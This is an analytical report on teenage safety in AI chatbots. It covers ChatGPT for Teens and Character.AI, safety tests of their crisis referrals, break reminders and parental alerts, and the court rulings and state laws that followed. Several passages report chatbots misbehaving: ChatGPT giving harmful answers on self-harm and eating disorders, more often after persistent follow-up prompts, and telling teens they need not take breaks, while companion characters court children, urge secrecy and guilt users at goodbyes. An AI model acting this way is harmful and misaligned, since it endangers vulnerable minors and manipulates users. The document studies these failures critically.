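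Fowler reports that after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, ChatGPT made fewer referrals in response to prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource. The share of replies naming a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, and the share referring to a hotline also fell by ten points. The share with no referral of any kind rose by only three points, so ChatGPT had probably become less likely to offer two sources of help in the same reply. A teenager who is afraid of phone calls could therefore be offered only a hotline.

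A chatbot can also refer a user to crisis resources in the same answer as harmful advice. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, which tested ChatGPT in 2025 under its former name, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ran a new test in October 2026. Brinsa reports that the researchers asked the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, suicide and self-harm from each of four free accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful, and some of these included crisis resources.

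The researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 answers they had judged safe. 49 of these conversations then produced a harmful answer, bringing the total to 98 of 120 (82%). That rate measures how often a determined user can get a harmful answer from ChatGPT, while the rate before the extra attempts is closer to what a teenager might see after asking once. Neither rate measures how often real teenagers get harmful answers, because the researchers chose risky questions.

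These results come entirely from the product a teenager would use, unlike the most widely quoted figure from the 2025 test. They and the Youth AI Safety Institute's finding that ChatGPT gave no instructions for self-harm or eating disorders may both be right, although they seem to conflict. The two groups asked different questions, and an answer can contain risky information without giving instructions. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the researchers did not apply their method consistently to different AI products.

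### Reminders and break prompts

OpenAI says ChatGPT for Teens has cues that consistently identify it as AI and reminders encouraging teenagers to step away (OpenAI). Reminders that a chatbot is not human address the tendency to see it as a person. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adolescents felt less close to a chatbot that said it had no feelings, although they only read a transcript. Adding a small on-screen label is a weaker intervention than changing how the chatbot talks.

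Break prompts address how much teenagers use a chatbot but let them decide whether to stop, unlike Character.AI's temporary two-hour limit. This is reasonable for a 17-year-old finishing an essay but may be too weak for a 13-year-old who can't stop talking to a chatbot at 2 am. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include figures on how many teenagers close the app after seeing a reminder. OpenAI could easily measure this by varying when reminders appear and comparing how long users continue.

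The chatbot's own replies can undermine a reminder to take a break. ChatGPT has told testers that they don't have to stop talking to it, so a teenager could see a reminder and then get a reply saying they can ignore it. The reply probably has more influence, because it responds to what the teenager has just said.

OpenAI also says it does not show advertisements to users it predicts are under 18, which removes one commercial reason to prolong their use. The company still benefits if teenagers form a habit and later become paying customers as adults.

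### Parental controls

Parents can manage a teenager's ChatGPT settings after the two link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept. OpenAI lists the settings and their defaults, some of which are relevant to attachment or privacy:

| Setting on a linked teenager's account | Default |
|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On |
| Use saved memories to personalise replies | On |
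| Voice mode | On |
| Use conversations to improve OpenAI's models | Off |
| Quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable | Off |

Defaults matter because many parents will never change them. OpenAI protects teenagers' privacy by keeping their chats out of training, but it leaves memory on, which can make a chatbot seem more caring. Quiet hours would be more effective than a break prompt at stopping late-night conversations, but only if a parent sets them. A teenager can link to only one parent at a time, so separated parents cannot both receive alerts.

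OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that parents who link their account to their teenager's cannot read conversations or see activity in real time, and that either side can unlink the accounts at any time. ChatGPT notifies the parent if the teenager does so. This arrangement respects an older teenager's independence, but it also means that the controls work best in families where the teenager has agreed to them. Some of the children at greatest risk will have parents who don't know they use ChatGPT.

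Character.AI sends parents reports on their child's activity and time spent on the platform (eSafety). A parent might learn from a report that their child spent three hours there on a school night, but not that a character had asked the child to keep a secret. The survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues suggests that total time is also a poor guide to danger.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI's parental alerts begin when software detects messages that suggest a serious risk of self-harm. A small team of trained reviewers then looks for signs of acute distress. If they find any, OpenAI notifies the parent by text message, email or push notification, without sending the conversation. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was adding alerts about eating disorders. It may also notify parents if it bans a teenager's account over conversations about violence.

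Several groups have tested the alerts:

| Test | Accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Common Sense Media test | Linked to a parent | Alerts often came more than 24 hours late |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026 | More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent | No alerts |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations | Four alerts |
| Center for Countering Digital Harm, October 2026 | Four accounts linked to parents for at least a day | Two parents received alerts, two did not |

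Common Sense Media published the first result after OpenAI introduced parental controls. An alert that arrives a day late is useless in an emergency, but it could still help a parent whose child has been getting worse for weeks.

In the institute's later test, a tester posing as a 13-year-old wrote about harming herself for 15 minutes on a new account, and nobody received an alert. Another tester wrote for 30 minutes on a different account and said she was planning to end her life, and again nobody received an alert. Fowler says even hour-long conversations on new accounts produced no alert. The institute concluded that the alerts depended on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on the severity of what a teenager wrote.

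Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) emphasises two alerts, while Fowler reports four from the institute's broader testing. Neither number is a detection rate, because one alert can cover a whole conversation and some mental health prompts shouldn't trigger one. The new accounts where testers described a crisis without triggering an alert are much stronger evidence of failure.

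OpenAI disputes the conclusion, saying in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Fowler acknowledges that OpenAI later disclosed a delay of several hours on newly linked accounts, but says some failures happened well after that.

In the October test, researchers waited at least a day after linking the accounts before they began, which should have been long enough for the controls to become active. Brinsa reports that parent accounts in Britain and Ireland received alerts within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. An alert therefore does not always require weeks of history, and activation delays may explain some of the institute's results. But a delay of several hours cannot explain why the American and Canadian parent accounts never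 received an alert, since the researchers kept checking for at least five days after testing ended.

There was only one account in each country, so the differences between countries could reflect chance, different judgments by reviewers or slightly different conversations, rather than alerts working better in some countries. Two out of four is also a very imprecise estimate of how often alerts work overall, as it is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

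All the alerts in the October test concerned suicide or self-harm. None concerned eating disorders, although the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first answers on that subject harmful. The new eating disorder alerts can work, since the Youth AI Safety Institute had received one a month earlier, on a paid account. But alerts respond to signs that the teenager is in danger, not to bad answers from ChatGPT, so a parent may not receive one when ChatGPT gives a curious child dangerous dieting advice.

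Each step in the system leaves some children out. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI correctly identifies 90% of teenage users, a third of those have linked their account to a parent's, and half of the crises on linked accounts lead to an alert. Parents would then learn of only 15% of teenagers' crises, assuming the steps are independent. Better crisis detection alone could at most double that figure, so persuading more families to link their accounts might help just as much.

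More alerts would also have drawbacks. If every mention of sadness produced one, parents would start to ignore them and teenagers would stop confiding in ChatGPT or take their problems elsewhere. Human review reduces false alarms, but it means strangers read some of a teenager's most private messages. An alert may also endanger a teenager who is afraid of the parent receiving it. OpenAI currently lets only eligible adults name a "Trusted Contact" for concerns about suicide. A version for teenagers could let them name an aunt or a school counsellor.

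### What bans might cost

Some teenagers might lose something valuable if companies stopped them from using chatbots. Many of the young people who told the Jed Foundation they used AI for their mental health had no one they trusted to confide in. An isolated 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot character every evening might have nothing to replace it with. Character.AI gave its teenage users less than a month's notice that it was ending their chats, and some may have felt they were losing a friend.

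Some evidence counts against this worry. The randomised trials in adults found no significant average benefit from companion chatbots, so most teenagers may not have lost much, though a few could have. Some teenagers on Reddit were disappointed by Character.AI's ban but thought it was the right decision, according to TechCrunch's *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*. They may not be typical, since users who felt devastated might not have wanted to say so publicly.

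The other worry is that teenagers will move to less safe apps, such as PolyBuzz, whose replies to goodbyes were manipulative more than twice as often as Character.AI's in the comparison by De Freitas and colleagues. Someone who moved to ChatGPT instead would find a chatbot that refuses sexual role-play, although it may still talk like a friend. The effect of the ban therefore depends on where teenagers went, which comments on Reddit cannot establish. Surveys could answer that by asking the same teenagers which apps they used before and after November 2025.

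The argument is stronger against proposals to ban teenagers from general-purpose assistants. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to keep under-18s off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. About 40% of Americans aged 9 to 17 mentioned ChatGPT when the institute asked about chatbots, and many use it for schoolwork. Teenagers who give their real age now get imperfect protections. If giving their real age meant losing access, many more would have a reason to claim to be adults. In the institute's own test, OpenAI's software failed to detect teenagers who did that. A ban could leave those teenagers with fewer protections than they have today.

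Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors also gives teenagers a reason to lie about their age, but it takes away much less than a ChatGPT ban would. Teenagers can still create stories with the characters, and they lose the feature in which testers found adult characters courting children. Closing open-ended chat on companion apps is therefore considerably easier to justify than closing ChatGPT to everyone under 18, at least until companies can tell how old their users are.

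## What courts have ruled and laws require

Character.AI and Meta voluntarily restricted teenagers' access to their characters, and either company could lift those restrictions. Lawsuits can make a company pay for past harm, while statutes can impose duties before anyone is hurt. In the United States, legislatures have moved faster than judges. Governors signed 16 chatbot bills in the first seven months of 2026, according to JCOTS, while the best-known court ruling only allowed a case to continue.

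### Whether a chatbot can be a defective product

Under US product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for an injury its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. In that case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company argued that product liability law did not apply to its chatbot because software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

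In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida rejected most of the company's arguments in an order that Garcia attached to her Senate testimony, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025). Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims "arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they concern ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app lacked age checks, a way to report problems and a setting to exclude indecent content, and that its characters had human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

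| Issue | What Conway decided in May 2025 | What she left open |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The app is a product for claims about its design | Whether the design was defective and caused the death |
| Negligence | Garcia had adequately alleged that the company owed a duty to reduce a foreseeable risk | Whether the company failed in that duty |
| Speech | She was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech at that stage | Whether it is speech |
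| The founders | Garcia could gather evidence about the court's power over them | Whether the court had that power |

Conway also let Garcia pursue claims about inadequate warnings, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Setzer rather than his mother. She removed Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case but kept Google in it.

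One surviving claim came close to the question of whether software can groom. Florida makes it a crime for a person to intentionally simulate sexual activity live online for a viewer they should know is under 16. Garcia argued that the company had broken this law through its characters. Conway let the claim proceed without deciding whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity, because neither side had properly argued the issue.

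In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the internet-law scholar Eric Goldman objects to separating an app's design from its expression. He argues that design choices are themselves expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. The distinction works reasonably well for a missing age check, which has little to do with what any character writes, but it works badly for training. If a company rewards a model for keeping users online and the model starts appealing to users' guilt, the reward is a design choice but the harm comes through words.

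A ruling by one federal trial judge does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive. The case later settled without resolving the questions Conway had left open.

### Whether its replies are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including through court-awarded damages. If it fully protects chatbot output, most injury claims would probably fail unless the output met the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*.

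Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive information. Conway agreed that the company could raise that right for them, but said it had not explained why words assembled by a language model are speech. The company then sought permission for an immediate appeal, warning that the order could affect millions of people's access to information (MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025)). The free-speech group FIRE supported the request, arguing in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway overlooked the expressive nature of AI output.

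Goldman considers it obvious that strings of words are speech and thinks the real question is who the speaker is. He is probably right that they are speech, but the law would still limit what a company could have its chatbot write to a child. US law already lets courts punish some speech, such as fraud and threats, and gives states more room to keep sexual material from minors. If chatbot replies are speech, the dispute would be about how much protection a particular reply deserves. Appeals to guilt are a harder case than sexual role-play because they fit none of the familiar exceptions.

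Courts have also disagreed about products designed to be engaging. Goldman points to an Illinois case, *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which the court rejected claims that Roblox had addicted its users, reasoning that expression does not lose protection just because it draws people in. A chatbot company could make the same argument about a character that teenagers find hard to stop talking to.

### Whether Section 230 covers a company's own model

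Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields companies from liability over comments, advertisements, pictures and videos on their platforms, as Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) explains. The protection applies to information that someone else provides. If an adult writes a sexual message to a child on a social network, the network can invoke Section 230 because it did not write the message.

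A chatbot's reply comes from the company's own system, which is a strong reason to think Section 230 does not cover it. The company could answer that the user's messages shaped the reply, or that another user wrote the persona. The second argument might protect a company that only displays that other user's description of a possessive boyfriend, but it is much weaker once the company's model uses the description to write new messages to a 13-year-old. Conway's order rested on product liability and speech, so it offers little guidance here.

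Section 230 may not bar claims about a platform's design, even where users provide the content. In a February 2026 ruling that was not about chatbots, a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's case against TikTok over features that allegedly keep children scrolling.

Later rulings have not answered the questions that *Garcia* left open. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI while a related case continued in state court. The dispute was about which court should hear the case, and the case does not concern a child.

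### California's first chatbot law

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that give humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. The law can apply even if a company does not market its chatbot as a companion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may be unsure whether the law covers their general-purpose tools.

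Under SB 243, a company must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also have, and publish, a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company has further duties if it knows that a user is a minor:

- It must tell the minor that they are talking to AI.
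- At least every three hours of continuous use, it must remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

The sexual content rule is narrow. A character that describes a sexual act in a written role-play has produced no image, and may not have told the child to do anything. The word "knows" also weakens the rule, because a company could argue that a girl telling a character she was nine did not mean the company knew her age, even though its servers had received the message.

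Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A rise in that number could result from better detection alone, as with Roblox's reports of exploitation.

Some advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after the legislature added exemptions that the industry had requested (JCOTS). One exempts bots in video games, but only if they discuss only the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A game character that will talk about anything would not qualify, but the law might still not apply to it if it keeps no memory of the player between sessions, because it could then hardly sustain a relationship.

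### The laws that start in 2027

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed her state's law on 28 October. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) provide the texts.

| | SB 243 (California) | SB 1119 (California) | S. 9051-B (New York) |
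|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Same definition | Most generative AI that holds a continuing conversation |
| Main approach | Disclosure, reminders and crisis referrals | Risk assessments, strict default settings and 14 kinds of behaviour to prevent | Ban on 12 kinds of features |
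| Who can sue | Anyone injured | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm or their parents | State attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | None, but people can claim damages | $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | $25,000 per violation |

SB 1119 limits a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day by default. It also turns off notifications and, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17, memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings, so a teenager whose parent has not linked an account keeps the defaults. ChatGPT's current defaults are almost the reverse.

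The company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child or praising the child excessively. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to hide their use or discouraging them from sharing a safety concern with a suitable adult. These rules cover much of the courtship, isolation and secrecy that make a chatbot's replies resemble grooming. The rule on breaks plausibly also covers the guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and his colleagues found.

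Under a newly enacted California law, a company that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must do at least one of two things: notify a linked parent, unless that could seriously endanger the child, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis helpline. A company could therefore comply without telling the parent at that point, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. If the company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant chats for at least three years.

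Preserving these chats matters to families. Garcia told senators in September 2025 that Character Technologies had not allowed her to see her son's last messages, claiming they were trade secrets. SB 1119 expressly leaves parents free to request a child's data under California's privacy law. It also bans companies from selling children's personal information gathered through a chatbot, but the ban doesn't take effect until July 2027, long after Character.AI's planned sale.

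SB 1119 requires large companies to commission an independent child-safety audit by January 2029 and every two years after that. Until 2032, it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A companion app the size of Character.AI would almost certainly be exempt, even though its characters may be riskier than a large company's assistant.

California's protections for minors also appear to have a six-month gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors and does not delay the deletion, so the deletion would normally take effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. Between those dates, companies may have no duty under either law to give minors reminders every three hours or to limit sexual content. SB 243's crisis protocol stays in force throughout.

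New York already had a law, passed in 2025, that requires companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol and to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at least daily and during chats of more than three hours (New York State Senate). Under the new law, a chatbot talking to a minor may not suggest that it is human or alive, that it has human emotions, or that it has a personal relationship with the user. It may not flatter the user, make emotional appeals or encourage secrecy. The law also bans sexually explicit output and content that promotes self-harm.

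The law defines a "minor" for these purposes as someone the company actually knows is under 18. Before offering the banned features, a company must use an approved method to determine that the user is not a known minor, and it cannot simply accept a user's claim to be an adult. This requirement makes the definition less of a weakness than the similar standard in SB 243.

One of New York's rules could weaken safety features if read literally. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would stop a persona from exploiting something a minor confided last week, but it could also stop a safety feature from detecting that a teenager has mentioned suicide every night for a month. SB 1119 avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory. New York's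 attorney general can write regulations under the law and could use them to clarify the rule.

### Congress

No federal chatbot law had passed by August 2026, according to JCOTS. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act had advanced furthest, passing the House of Representatives. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, give minors crisis resources, and remind them to take a break after three hours. The GUARD Act, which had only been introduced, would ban minors from AI companions and require age checks. Any bill that does not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

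### Other countries

In Australia, industry codes under the Online Safety Act have applied to AI companion chatbots since March 2026. They require companies to prevent conversations with children that are sexual or that encourage suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and to check users' ages where a chatbot could produce such material. The codes directly address the most dangerous subjects but do less about emotional manipulation.

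The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, mainly concerns content that users share with one another or find through search engines. It can therefore cover a platform where people publish personas, but its original wording left unclear whether it covered a chatbot that talks privately to one user. In February 2026, the government announced plans to apply the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The change might not cover appeals to guilt or requests for secrecy, because these are not usually illegal in themselves.

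The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating manipulation itself. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit people's vulnerability due to age, to distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the harm must be significant, the ban is difficult to apply to a single manipulative message, and a regulator would probably need evidence of a repeated pattern and its effects on children. The Act does not set a minimum age for using chatbots.

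### Objections and replies

Opponents of these laws argue that they restrict speech, including teenagers' right to read what a chatbot writes. Legislators can reduce the risk of restricting speech by regulating how a product works, such as its memory or session length, rather than what it expresses. California's time limits should therefore be easier to defend than New York's ban on output framed as a chatbot's personal opinions, since a 17-year-old who asks which of two poems is better has a reasonable interest in the answer. JCOTS recommends targeting design features for both minors and adults.

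Age checks can reduce users' privacy. New York requires companies to offer more than one method, including at least one that does not rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. California relies mainly on age information from a device's operating system or app store, so chatbot companies do not each have to collect documents. Companies can also avoid checking ages in California by giving everyone the protections meant for children. These measures reduce the loss of privacy, but a shared phone may send the parent's age instead of the child's.

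In June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. That decision helps states that want to keep minors away from sexual chatbots. It is less clear that a state can require the same checks for a general-purpose assistant, because most of its replies are suitable for children.

Business groups also complain that vague definitions cover harmless products. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the New York bill covered tutoring tools, coding assistants and customer service bots. The final law exempts customer service, research and technical tools, but generally only if they cannot answer questions on other subjects. It still covers an assistant that helps with chemistry and also discusses loneliness. Adam Raine's case justifies this, because he started out using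 a chatbot for homework.

The objection is stronger for game characters because New York's law has no exemption for video games and bans output suggesting that a chatbot is a fictional character who is human or alive. Read literally, the law could stop a 16-year-old from talking to Fortnite's Darth Vader, even with a parent's permission. A rule against characters who pursue romance with children or ask them for secrecy would address the danger without banning ordinary make-believe.

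California's legislators won over some of the industry. In April 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. OpenAI supported the final version, which it said combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools (Lecher). Its support suggests that a large company considers the duties workable, though OpenAI can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor can.

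Companies would also prefer one national standard to different rules in every state. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. However, his December 2025 executive order exempts child-safety protections, as JCOTS notes, and an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress could, and the proposed SAFE BOTs Act would set national rules for chatbots used by minors and block state laws on the same matters. States reply that waiting for Congress has left children with little protection. A national law requiring only disclosures and three-hour reminders would be simpler for companies, but if it also blocked state laws, it would remove most of what California and New York have just added.

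### Enforcement so far

No court in the cases described here has ruled on whether a company met its duties under these new laws. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on older consumer-protection laws (Levy). SB 1119's main duties and New York's new bans have not yet taken effect. JCOTS warns that attorneys general often lack the staff and money to enforce such laws.

The suit over the nine-year-old who used PolyBuzz may be an early test of California's chatbot law, SB 243. If her mother relies on the law's protections for minors, the court may have to decide whether a child's message to a character is enough for the company to "know" her age, and whether written sexual role-play breaches the rule on sexually explicit conduct. A ruling for the company on either point would show how little SB 243 protects children and would make the delay until July 2027 more serious.
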